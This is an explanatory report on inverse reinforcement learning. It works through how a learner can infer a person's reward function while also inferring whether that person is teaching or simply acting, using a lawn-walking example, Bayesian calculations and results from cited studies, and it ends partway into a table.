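# Inferring whether a demonstrator is teaching or simply acting while learning a reward

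## Learning a reward from someone who may be acting or teaching

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes a person's sequence of actions, called a *demonstration*, and infers from it a *reward function*, which scores states or actions according to what the person wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the machine learns by trial and error how to earn a high score.

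The inverse problem matters because people often cannot write the reward function down. Chess is an easy case because a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Programs that learned from this score through self-play have surpassed the best human players. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the machine-learning work and its older counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which reinforcement learning provides no guidance on the right reward function. Designers who write one anyway easily get it wrong, as Milli and Dragan (2019) point out in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, a paper about learners that have the wrong idea of the person they are watching.

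Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reason for learning a person's reward function instead of just copying their actions, which is that the reward function describes the task compactly and carries over to new conditions, where a machine can use it to work out new behaviour. For example, if a bridge on someone's route to work closes, a record of her usual turns is little use, but knowing that she dislikes hills and heavy traffic still helps the machine choose another route.

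The method's largest published use, as far as Rawat and Rust know, is also in route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred travellers' preferences from trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on, over a road network of some 200 million states. With the inferred preferences, the system reproduced the person's exact route on about 50% of driving trips, compared with about 43% for a hand-designed cost built from travel time plus penalties. The method assumed that the drivers were simply trying to reach their destinations, and this was correct because they weren't trying to teach a machine.

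### From behaviour to a probability for each reward

Behaviour alone is rarely enough to determine a person's reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first machine-learning treatment of the problem, called this difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. The set always includes the function that assigns zero to everything, because that function makes all behaviour optimal. Even perfect knowledge of how the person behaves in one environment may not be enough. Rawat and Rust describe a class of changes to a reward function that leave a person's choices the same, although the original and changed functions can predict different choices in a new environment.

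Ramachandran and Amir's answer was to stop looking for one reward function and to give every candidate a probability. The machine starts with a *prior*, the probability of each candidate before it has seen any evidence. It then needs a model of the person, which supplies the probability of this demonstration if that were the reward. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(r | d) = P(d | r) P(r) / Σ P(d | r′) P(r′)

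Here r is a reward function, d is the demonstration, and the sum runs over all the candidates r′. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of r after seeing d. A common shorthand is P(r | d) ∝ P(d | r) P(r), where ∝ means "proportional to". To use it, we compute the right-hand side for every candidate, then rescale the results to add up to one.

Most of the trouble in what follows comes from P(d | r), the model of the person. If the model allowed only perfect behaviour, a single slip would rule out the true reward for good. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, so that better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible. The standard formula for this is the *softmax rule*, which some papers call the Boltzmann model. In state s, the person picks action a with probability

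P(a | s, r) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / τ)

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward, under r, of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number τ is the *temperature*, and it sets how noisy the person is. Suppose two actions differ in Q by one point. At τ = 1 the person takes the better one 73% of the time. At τ = 0.1 she practically always does, and at τ = 10 she does so 52% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

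Economists know the same formula as the multinomial logit, but they interpret its randomness differently. Rawat and Rust explain that, in the economists' version, the person always takes the best action according to their own tastes, which an observer sees only in part. Ramachandran and Amir treat the randomness as the person's own error. Either way, the rule is well established. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies where the rule predicted human actions well or helped machines learn from them, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it as the standard model of the expert.

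Ramachandran and Amir further assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that her way of choosing actions stays the same over time, whatever she has done or seen before. These assumptions exclude someone who is exploring the environment or who picks actions for the benefit of an observer.

### Two demonstrators and two learners

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between acting and teaching with the example of cooking a chicken. Someone cooking it for dinner works efficiently and keeps the raw meat away from other food. Someone teaching a beginner might wash her hands thoroughly and in plain view, mainly to show that raw meat must not touch anything else.

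The model of the teacher comes from psychological work on teaching by example. To teach the idea of an even number, a person could offer 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both sequences would be equally probable if someone drew three even numbers at random, with replacement, from a finite stock. A good teacher prefers 2, 18, 202 because a pupil who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably think the idea is "the number 2". Helpful examples have to fit the right idea and fit rival ideas badly.

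Milli and Dragan express the contrast between acting and teaching in four definitions, each building on the one before. They write r(d) for the reward of a whole demonstration d and, for simplicity, give all reward functions the same prior probability.

1. The *literal demonstrator* acts to do the task well, with some noise, and without regard to an observer. She gives demonstration d with probability H₀(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d)). This is the softmax rule again, with whole demonstrations in place of single actions and a temperature of one.
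2. The *literal learner* assumes that the demonstrator is literal and applies Bayes' rule: L₀(r | d) ∝ H₀(d | r).
3. The *pedagogic demonstrator* chooses demonstrations that help a literal learner infer the reward: H₁(d | r) ∝ L₀(r | d).
4. The *pedagogic learner* assumes that the demonstrator is pedagogic and applies Bayes' rule to that: L₁(r | d) ∝ H₁(d | r).

Each learner then takes the reward function with the highest posterior probability as its estimate. Some papers call the pedagogic learner "pragmatic", after the pragmatic listener in linguistics, who interprets an utterance by considering why the speaker chose it.

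In this form, the four formulas look almost the same and differ in how they are rescaled. A learner's probabilities add up to one across reward functions for a fixed demonstration, while a demonstrator's add up to one across demonstrations for a fixed reward function. If a demonstration fits many reward functions, the literal learner believes only modestly in each of them, so the pedagogic demonstrator, who takes those beliefs into account, tends to avoid it.

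How strongly she avoids it depends on the model. Ho and colleagues raise the literal learner's posterior to a power α before rescaling. At α = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, α = 1 gives the third formula above, and as α grows her choices concentrate on the single most informative demonstration. In their experiments, Milli and Dragan instead give the demonstrator the ordinary task reward plus a bonus for every gain in the literal learner's belief in the truth, so teaching competes with doing the task.

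The sequence could continue, with a demonstrator teaching the pedagogic learner, a further learner allowing for that, and so on. Milli and Dragan say that in theory the pair always does better at a deeper level, and they cite a proof that the sequence converges whenever the sets of rewards and demonstrations are discrete. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead solves directly for an equilibrium, where the person's way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them already fit each other. There may be several equilibria. Suppose a person has a blue button and a red one. If she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, it is sensible for her to press blue when she wants red, though the more natural convention of matching colors would also be sensible if both followed it.

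Fisac and colleagues use a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share one reward function but only the person knows it. She does better if the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it rather than just do the task. In their simulated kitchen, the robot had to help cook one of four recipes without being told which. With a fairly reliable simulated person, a pedagogic demonstrator and a pragmatic robot made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a demonstrator who disregarded the robot's beliefs and a robot that used standard inverse reinforcement learning. When the simulated person was very noisy, the gap shrank to 29% versus 24%. The 97% result comes from a simulated teacher who behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot's model predicted, and real cooks may match the model less well.

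### A walk on the pavement

Milli and Dragan's example is small enough to work by hand. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed and has to learn whether walking on the grass is too. It watches one person walk to a goal that she can reach by either route.

Take the literal demonstrator first. If grass is allowed, the two routes earn the same reward, so the softmax rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement. (Strictly, the rule leaves a small chance of a lapse. With a penalty of 5 points and a temperature of one it is about 0.7%, which the example rounds to zero.)

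Now suppose the literal learner starts with an even prior, 1/2 for "allowed" and 1/2 for "forbidden". If it sees a walk on the grass, it becomes certain that grass is allowed, because a literal demonstrator never walks on forbidden grass. If it sees a walk on the pavement, Bayes' rule gives "forbidden" a probability of

(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

The pedagogic demonstrator chooses her action based on how it would change the literal learner's beliefs. When grass is allowed, walking on it would raise the learner's belief in the truth to 1, while taking the pavement would lower it to 1/3. A keen teacher, with a large α, therefore always takes the grass, but at α = 1 she would take it only three times in four. When grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement, since walking on the grass would convince the learner that it is allowed.

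A pedagogic learner assumes the demonstrator would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so after she walks on the pavement, it gives "forbidden" a probability of 1.

| Demonstrator | Route if grass is allowed | Route if grass is forbidden | Right belief in "forbidden" after a pavement walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | grass 1/2, pavement 1/2 | pavement | 2/3 |
| Pedagogic | grass | pavement | 1 |

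When the teacher has α = 1, the pedagogic learner's belief is 4/5. Further rounds of the recursion raise it to 6/7 and then 8/9, approaching the certainty that a teacher with a much larger α produces immediately.

Each learner is right about its own kind of person. The errors appear when the learner and the person do not match.

Suppose grass is allowed and the person is simply walking somewhere. By chance she takes the pavement. The pedagogic learner wrongly assumes she chose her route to teach, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, when the evidence supports a probability of only 2/3. If she crosses the grass the next day, the learner can't easily recover, because no keen teacher would produce both walks under either reward function, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. A learner that expects the gentler teacher avoids this problem because it raises the probability only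 to 4/5, and one walk on the grass corrects it.

Suppose instead that grass is forbidden and the person takes the pavement to show this. She would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so a learner that knows she is teaching can conclude that it is forbidden. The literal learner's inference is too weak, because it gives only a 2/3 probability to grass being forbidden. Repetition reduces this error. A second pavement walk raises the probability to 4/5, a third to 8/9 and a fifth to 32/33.

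If the two learners had to give a single answer after one pavement walk, both would answer "forbidden", and both would be wrong equally often with a literal demonstrator. They differ in confidence, and how much that matters depends on what the robot does next. A robot facing a very long detour might sensibly cross the grass if it thought there was a one-in-three chance that this was allowed, but it would never do so if it put the chance at zero.

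The same walk on the same pavement therefore warrants a belief of 2/3 or of 1, depending on the person's *type*, literal or pedagogic, which her route does not reveal. Ho and colleagues found that people who were asked to teach took different paths from people who were asked only to do the task. Other facts about people also matter when learning a reward, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites earlier work in which modeling a person's uncertainty or mistakes improved the inferred reward. A learner that does not know the person's type could assume one, and Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking of which wrong assumption is less harmful. It could also give each type a prior probability and infer both the type and the reward from the same demonstration.

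## The demonstrator's type as a hidden variable beside the reward

A learner that doesn't know whether a person is teaching can treat her type the way Ramachandran and Amir treat the reward function, and give each possibility a probability. Statisticians call an unseen quantity of this kind a *latent variable*. With z for the type, which is either literal or pedagogic, Bayes' rule becomes

P(r, z | d) ∝ P(d | r, z) P(r) P(z)

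Here P(z) is the prior over types, and P(d | r, z) is the model of the person, given by the literal demonstrator's formula when z is literal and the pedagogic demonstrator's formula when z is pedagogic. The calculation is the same as before, except that it covers every pair of a reward function and a type. Multiplying P(r) by P(z) assumes that what people want doesn't affect how likely they are to teach. A designer who doubts this can give each pair its own prior probability.

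The robot usually cares about the reward function, and it gets the probability of each one by adding up over the types:

P(r | d) = Σ_z P(r, z | d)

Adding up over reward functions instead gives the probability of each type:

P(z | d) = Σ_r P(r, z | d)

A *type-inferring learner* infers the demonstrator's type along with the reward. The literal learner and the pedagogic learner are the special cases where the prior on "pedagogic" is 0 and 1, respectively. Each gives one type zero probability, which Bayes' rule can't raise, so its belief about the demonstrator's type never changes, whatever she does.

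Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, derived this joint model for robots. They call the type a *teaching strategy*, and it can be any rule that links what a person wants to convey to what she does. In one of their examples, an autonomous car follows a car driven by a human. If the human slows down, she may be showing the robot that it should slow down too, or she may be inviting it to pass.

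The same calculation applies to a newspaper reader in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, who must learn about the mayoral candidates and the newspaper's reliability at the same time. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), the hidden variable is the speaker's planning horizon instead of the type.

### The joint calculation on the grass example

The robot that watches someone walk past a lawn now has four possibilities to weigh, because grass may be allowed or forbidden and the walker may be literal or pedagogic. Suppose it gives each reward function and each type a prior of 1/2, so that each pair starts at 1/4. The walker takes the pavement. A literal walker does this half the time if grass is allowed, a keen teacher never does, and both always do if grass is forbidden. Multiplying and rescaling gives the joint posterior. (The probabilities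 for the grass example in this section are this report's own arithmetic, with the same rounding as before.)

| After one pavement walk | Literal | Pedagogic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass allowed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Grass forbidden | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The learner's belief in "allowed" is 0.2, between the literal learner's 1/3 and the pedagogic learner's 0. Its belief in "pedagogic" has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. Before the walk, when it knew nothing about the grass, the learner expected a literal walker to take the pavement with probability 3/4 and a pedagogic walker to take it with probability 1/2. A pavement walk is therefore mild evidence that she is literal.

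The two beliefs are connected. The type-inferring learner's belief about the reward is always an average of the beliefs that the literal and pedagogic learners would hold, weighted by how probable each type is after the demonstration:

0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2

The learner has to use the weights 0.6 and 0.4, because the original halves would give 1/6. It also has to average over the two types. If it first settled on the likelier type and then inferred the reward, it would pick "literal" and assign "allowed" a probability of 1/3, ignoring the 40% chance that she was teaching.

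Reward and type were independent in the prior but are dependent in the posterior. If grass is allowed, the walker is certainly literal, and if it is forbidden, the two types are equally likely.

A walk on the grass still shows at once that grass is allowed. It also raises the probability that the walker is pedagogic to 2/3, because a pedagogic walker is twice as likely as a literal one to cross the lawn when grass is allowed. If she takes the pavement one day and the grass the next, the type-inferring learner concludes that grass is allowed and that she is literal. The pedagogic learner would have to divide zero by zero after these two walks. Any prior below 1 on "pedagogic" avoids this, because a literal walker could take both.

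### One type per person, per demonstration or per action

With more than one demonstration, the designer has to decide how long a type lasts. The person may keep one type throughout, change type between demonstrations, or switch between teaching and simply acting from one action to the next. Let i number the demonstrations and t the actions within each, and let π(a | s, r, z) be the probability that a person of type z takes action a in state s when her reward function is r. The probability of all her actions is then one of the following.

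- Type fixed for the person: Σ_z P(z) Π_i Π_t π(a_it | s_it, r, z)
- New type for each demonstration: Π_i Σ_z P(z) Π_t π(a_it | s_it, r, z)
- New type for each action: Π_i Π_t Σ_z P(z) π(a_it | s_it, r, z)

The lines differ only in the position of the sum. With a fixed type, the model multiplies the probabilities of all her actions under each type, then averages the two products, which gives a *mixture of products*. With a new type for each action, it averages each action's probability over the two types, then multiplies the averages, which gives a *product of mixtures*.

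Suppose one person takes the pavement on three walks. Each walk counts as a separate lesson, so a keen teacher would cross the lawn every time if grass were allowed. If her type is fixed, the three walks have probability 1/2 × (1/2)³ = 1/16 when grass is allowed, since only a literal walker could have produced them, and probability 1 when it is forbidden. The posterior probability that grass is allowed is then 1/17, or 0.059. If her type is redrawn on each walk, each pavement walk has probability 1/4 when grass is allowed, because she is literal half the time and a literal walker takes the pavement half the time. The three walks then have probability 1/64, and the posterior probability that grass is allowed is 1/65, or 0.015.

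Both learners put the probability of "allowed" at 0.2 after the first walk, and they differ from then on. The learner that assumes a fixed type has also inferred that if grass is allowed, this walker must be literal. A literal walker could easily take the pavement again, so her next pavement walk only doubles the odds against "allowed". The learner that expects a new type each time starts again from an even chance that the walker is teaching. A teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed, so each further pavement walk quadruples the odds against "allowed".

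When each walk contains a single choice, drawing a new type for each demonstration is equivalent to drawing a new type for each action. The two differ if the three choices all belong to one walk past three lawns.

| Belief in "allowed" after three pavement choices | Three walks past one lawn | One walk past three lawns |
|---|---|---|
| Type fixed for the person | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| New type for each demonstration | 0.015 | 0.059 |
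| New type for each action | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Losey and O'Malley assume that a person's strategy stays the same, and add that a learner could handle a changing one by gradually forgetting old evidence or by modelling the switches. Their simulations also show what happens when the learner is wrong about how long a strategy lasts. A simulated person points out one short screw, and the robot sorts ten others into short and long. Some simulated people help the robot by pointing to a screw close to the borderline, and others point to any short screw at random. One robot never updates its prior over these two strategies. In the terms used here, it is multiplying mixtures, although each simulated person has a fixed strategy.

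After one interaction, the robot that never updated did exactly as well as the robot with the full joint model, just as the two grass learners agree at 0.2 after one walk. Over repeated interactions, the joint robot made fewer errors. When 90% of people gave borderline examples and both robots started from an even prior, the robot that never updated did worse than one that assumed everyone gave borderline examples. The joint robot caught up with an ideal learner that knew each person's strategy.

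Real people may not keep to one strategy. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, note that modelling a person as switching among several simple types had made sense in earlier experiments with human players, as an alternative to one complicated type that contained them all. Someone cooking with a child might teach while handling the chicken and just cook while boiling the rice.

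A designer who is unsure how often a person teaches can treat that frequency as a latent variable. This *mixture weight* is the probability that an action comes from the pedagogic model. It is usually written α, but is unrelated to the exponent α in Ho and colleagues' model of a teacher. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) built such a learner for a search system that asks a person, "Is this word relevant to the target?" A naive user judges only the word shown. A planning user thinks about what the system will ask next, and may say yes to a poor match because that steers the search towards better ones. The system assumes that each answer comes from the planning model with probability α and from the naive model otherwise. It starts with every value of α equally likely and infers α together with the target.

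In simulations by Peltola and colleagues, the mixture learner did about as well as a learner with the correct model of the user, whether the user was naive or planning. A learner that assumed planning did markedly worse when the user was naive. In a study with ten students and researchers, participants got better results with the mixture learner than with a learner that took every answer at face value. The study did not include a learner that always assumed planning, so the gain could have come from inferring α or just from allowing for planning.

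On the lawn, a learner that starts with every α equally likely puts "allowed" at 1/33, or 0.030, after three pavement walks. This falls between the 0.059 for a learner that assumes a fixed type and the 0.015 for one that assumes a new type for every walk. The three learners differ only in their prior over α. A fixed type is the same as an α that is either 0 or 1, with an even chance of each, and a new type for every walk, with known odds, is the same as an α of exactly 1/2. Each pavement walk lowers a learner's estimate of α more when its prior is more spread out.

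A wrong assumption about how long a type lasts can also prevent the learner from ever identifying it. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) examines this problem for an agent that has to coordinate with others whose behaviour it doesn't know. The standard method multiplies together the probabilities that a type gives to all of a player's past actions, which suits a fixed type. But if the player switches between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B, both types have a probability of zero once both actions have appeared, and the method breaks down.

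Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them fixes this case but makes others worse. One of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's counterexamples has the same structure as a keen teacher crossing an open lawn. Each walk across the grass has probability 1 under the pedagogic model and 1/2 under the literal one. Multiplying gives odds of 2 to 1 for "pedagogic" after one walk, 4 to 1 after two and 8 to 1 after three. Adding gives totals of 1 and 1/2, then 2 and 1, then 3 and 3/2, so the belief in "pedagogic" stays at 2/3 however many times she crosses. They prove that adding works if the types never choose the same action and never randomise, but on an open lawn a literal walker randomises and sometimes chooses the same action as a pedagogic one.

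The learner can still infer the correct reward in such cases. Suppose grass is allowed and the walker teaches on half of her walks, so that she takes the pavement one time in four. A learner that assumes a fixed type will soon see both routes and become certain that grass is allowed and that she is literal. It is correct about the grass, but it will keep expecting her to take the pavement half the time.

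### When behaviour does not reveal the type

Even with the right assumption about duration, a person's behaviour may not reveal her type. If grass is forbidden, literal and pedagogic walkers both always take the pavement. For a learner that assumes a fixed type, the belief in "pedagogic" starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.4, 0.44 and 0.47 over the first three pavement walks. The first walk lowers it because a pedagogic walker would not take the pavement if grass were allowed. The belief then climbs back towards 0.5 because "allowed" becomes less credible, and the two types behave identically when grass is forbidden. After ten walks, the probability of "allowed" is 0.0005 and that of "pedagogic" is 0.4998, so the learner has inferred the reward but not the person's type.

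On an open lawn, the learner can infer the demonstrator's type from repeated walks. A literal walker mixes her routes and takes three walks on average to use both, at which point the learner is certain that she is literal. A keen teacher crosses the grass every time, so the learner's belief that she is pedagogic rises to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 over the first three walks and reaches 32/33 after five.

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that when types are fixed and the prior excludes none of them, the learner eventually predicts the other player's future behaviour correctly. They stress that correct predictions don't guarantee that the learner has found the true type. In the forbidden lawn example, the robot predicts every walk perfectly but still can't tell whether the walker is teaching or just going to work.

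The unresolved type is harmless as long as the walker keeps passing the same lawn. It matters if she then passes another lawn with its own rules, because the robot has to interpret her route there. If she stays on the pavement, the robot will give "allowed" a probability of 0.2, instead of the 1/3 it would have given had it known she was literal.

Losey and O'Malley found the same thing in a larger simulation. Simulated people demonstrated how to move around an 8-by-8 grid, using strategies that ranged from −1 (favouring nearby low-reward squares) to +1 (favouring nearby high-reward squares). The robot's errors about the strategy grew when people were most precise, because people with different strategies above zero then gave almost the same demonstrations. When some of the people's actions were completely random, the robot misjudged their strategies more often but learned to behave about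 as well as a robot that knew the strategy. The joint robot usually did better than robots that assumed −1 or +1 for everyone. Losey and O'Malley did not compare it with a robot that assumed 0, the ordinary literal learner, so the simulation doesn't show that inferring the strategy improves on the usual method.

The reward may also be unidentifiable. Suppose the robot considers a third reward function, under which the walker likes grass. A gentle teacher, whose exponent is 1 in Ho and colleagues' model, crosses an open lawn three times in four to show that it is open, assuming the teacher thinks the robot is only wondering whether grass is allowed. A literal walker who gets 1.1 points of enjoyment from the grass also crosses it three times in four, by the softmax rule at a temperature of one. The robot cannot tell the two apart however many times it watches them pass this lawn, but it should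 choose a detour over the grass only for the literal walker. An unknown type thus adds to the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described.

More evidence of the same sort doesn't help the robot, but watching the walker when she thinks she is alone can. The teacher would stop teaching and cross the grass half the time, and the grass lover would keep to three times in four. Watching her on other tasks also helps if the two types would behave differently there, because her type stays the same even when the reward changes.

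The robot can test the demonstrator's type most directly on a task whose reward it already knows, provided the types would behave differently there. It learns nothing about her type from a lawn it knows is forbidden. If it knows the lawn is open, a single walk on the pavement proves that she is literal, and each walk on the grass doubles the odds that she is a keen teacher.

What the demonstrator was told is also evidence of their type, and it enters through the prior probability that they are teaching. Drivers using a navigation app have no reason to teach it, so a prior near 0 makes sense for them. In the experiment whose data Milli and Dragan used, some participants were told that another person would see their demonstration and that this learner's points would be added to their own bonus. A prior well above 1/2 seems reasonable for these participants, although people told to teach may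 not teach in the way the model describes.

People seem to use the surroundings when they make this judgement. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed participants a moving dot that represented a person walking and asked whether the movement was meant to communicate with someone watching from above. Participants gave higher ratings to repetitive paths and to paths that would be unlikely if the person were pursuing any ordinary goal in the world. When physical barriers could explain the same paths, the average rating dropped from 4.6 out of 7 to 3.0.

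Royka and colleagues' model of these judgements sums the probability of the movement over all the goals the walker might have had, much as the type posterior sums over reward functions. No destination easily explains why a walker would cross a lawn, come back and cross it again. Similarly, participants in Milli and Dragan's data were more likely to loop several times over the safe squares when asked to teach. The comparison is not exact, because Royka and colleagues contrasted communicating with acting on the world, and a pedagogic demonstrator often does both.

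### Learning the prior from many people

When the robot sees only one or two demonstrations from each person, its prior over types continues to affect what it infers about the reward. If p is the prior on "pedagogic", the robot's belief in "allowed" after one pavement walk is (1 − p)/(3 − p). That is 0.31 at p = 0.1 and 0.05 at p = 0.9, so a robot that rules out any hypothesis with a probability below 10% would act differently in the two cases.

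A robot that meets many people can learn p from them. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* (Tripp, Feldman and Idsardi, 2021) uses the structure this requires in a model of how infants learn words. Each speaker either knows the correct labels for things or doesn't, and each social group has its own proportion of knowledgeable speakers. The child's beliefs about a group serve as the prior for a new speaker from it. For demonstrations, the proportion would be the share of people who teach, and the groups might be users who have read a manual and passers-by who don't know that the robot is learning.

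The robot can estimate the share p without identifying anybody's type. Suppose it watches 100 people walk once each past a lawn it knows is open, and 20 take the pavement. Only literal walkers take the pavement there, and they do so half the time, so about 40 of the 100 are literal and p is about 0.6. If the next walker takes the pavement at a lawn the robot doesn't know, the probability of "allowed" is 1/6. The estimate depends on the two models being right and on the new walker being in the same situation as the hundred. People who teach a household robot, for example, may not bother to teach a delivery robot in the street.

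Albrecht and colleagues found, in a large set of simulated games, that the prior over types can significantly affect an agent's long-run payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans. They also found that automatic methods could compute priors with consistent effects. Losey and O'Malley suggest that designers use data from earlier trials to add strategies that the robot had not considered. This helps where no prior can, because if a person's real strategy isn't on the list, the robot will divide its belief among the wrong ones.

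### Type, noise and degree

The noise in these models, set by the temperature τ, is easy to confuse with the type. Temperature has no effect on a literal walker on an open lawn, where both routes earn the same and she picks each with probability 1/2. Where the grass is forbidden, with a penalty of 5 points, her lapse rate rises from 0.7% at τ = 1 to 27% at τ = 5. Teaching, by contrast, leads the walker to favour the grass where it is open, which no temperature can make a literal walker do.

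Noise can still hide the demonstrator's type. Milli and Dragan give the literal and pedagogic models separate temperatures. A very noisy teacher chooses almost at random, so on an open lawn she looks like a literal walker.

The other quantity is how strongly a person teaches, which Milli and Dragan set with a weight κ on the demonstrator's bonus for raising the literal learner's belief in the truth. On an open lawn, with an even prior, crossing the grass raises that belief by 1/2 and taking the pavement lowers it by 1/6, so the bonus makes the grass worth 2κ/3 points more than the pavement. At a temperature of one, a literal demonstrator, who has κ = 0, crosses half the time, while a walker with κ = 1 crosses 66% of the time and one with κ = 5 crosses 97% of the time. The exponent in Ho and colleagues' formula also measures degree, but its scale doesn't include the literal demonstrator, because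 a person with an exponent of zero ignores the task.

Degree and noise are hard to separate. On an open lawn, only the ratio of κ to τ affects the route, so doubling both changes nothing. When the grass is forbidden, a walker with κ = 5 and τ = 1 would step on it about once in 4,000 walks, and one with κ = 10 and τ = 2 about once in 340. A learner could tell the two apart in principle, but only after watching a very large number of walks.

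A partial teacher can also look like a person who teaches part of the time. A walker with κ of about 1.65 crosses an open lawn three times in four, and so does one who is a keen teacher on a random half of her walks and literal on the rest. A crowd split evenly between keen teachers and literal walkers crosses equally often overall. Repeated walks by the same people would identify the crowd, because some would always cross and others would cross half the time. They wouldn't distinguish the partial teacher from the part-time one, because both cross with probability 3/4 on every walk.

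Replacing a continuous degree with a yes-or-no type loses some detail, but a simulation of a related problem suggests that this may be tolerable. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022), a person can either correct a robot or switch it off, and her choice between the two is evidence about the reward if she makes it with care. Milli varied how careful the simulated person was and how careful the learner assumed she was. When she chose with at least moderate care, a learner that misjudged how careful she was ended up with nearly the same beliefs as one that knew. When she chose at random and the learner treated her choice as evidence, its beliefs were far off and its expected loss was high.

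## Which wrong assumption about the type costs more

A designer can assume one type for everybody instead of building a learner that infers types, but the learner will then misread some people. On the lawn, the literal learner stayed too unsure when the walker was teaching, and the pedagogic learner became certain without good reason when she wasn't. Comparing these errors across tasks requires a *payoff*, a number for how well a person and a learner do together.

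Milli and Dragan prove that, on any task, a literal learner paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic learner paired with a literal person. They conclude that it may be safer to assume the person is literal. However, one premise of the proof can fail, and the conclusion is easy to overstate.

### Games with a shared payoff

In a *common-payoff game*, every player receives the same payoff, but the players can still do badly if one of them lacks information that another has. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described learning from people as a game of this kind, and Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen uses that game. Chance picks the reward function from a prior that both players know, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players observe the state, choose actions, see each other's choice and receive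 the same reward. Recent papers such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) call these *assistance games*.

The robot's aim is to get the person what she wants, without coming to want it for itself. For example, if it sees her go for coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows when a person does better by teaching. She makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning then concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes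 that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if the robot weren't there. The example shows that a person facing a robot that learns this way can sometimes do better by acting differently. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that demonstrations designed to teach a standard learner beat expert demonstrations on all three of their measures. They warn designers to expect experienced users to teach.

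In principle, one could compute the best pair of strategies for the person and the robot together, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes this planning as still intractable while the robot is running. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant each learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated interactions. However, both must follow their part of the algorithm, and a designer can program only the robot.

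### What a matched pair gains

Pedagogic learners do very well with people who really are teaching, as Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen shows. In a version with two recipes, the cook wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad and knew what the robot believed would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot that sees the same wait fails to infer the right recipe.

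With four recipes, the teaching cook and pragmatic robot beat the standard pair at every level of noise that Fisac and colleagues tried. They scored 70% against 38% with a moderately noisy cook, and 100% against 71% with a perfectly rational one. These figures compare one matched pair with another, so they don't show how a pragmatic robot does with a cook who isn't thinking about the robot.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested all four combinations with two simulated robots and three coloured blocks. There were 35 possible goals, such as stacks and pyramids, and a demonstration often fitted more than one. For example, if the green and red blocks are close together and the goal is to have the blue block near the green one, a naive teacher might move the blue block to the other two. The learner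 then can't tell whether the goal was to put it near green or near red. A pedagogical teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained the pedagogical teacher by rewarding it whenever it could infer its own goal from its actions. When two goals were easy to confuse, this teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for the naive teacher. They then multiplied the share of goals the learner inferred correctly by the share it could reach.

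| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
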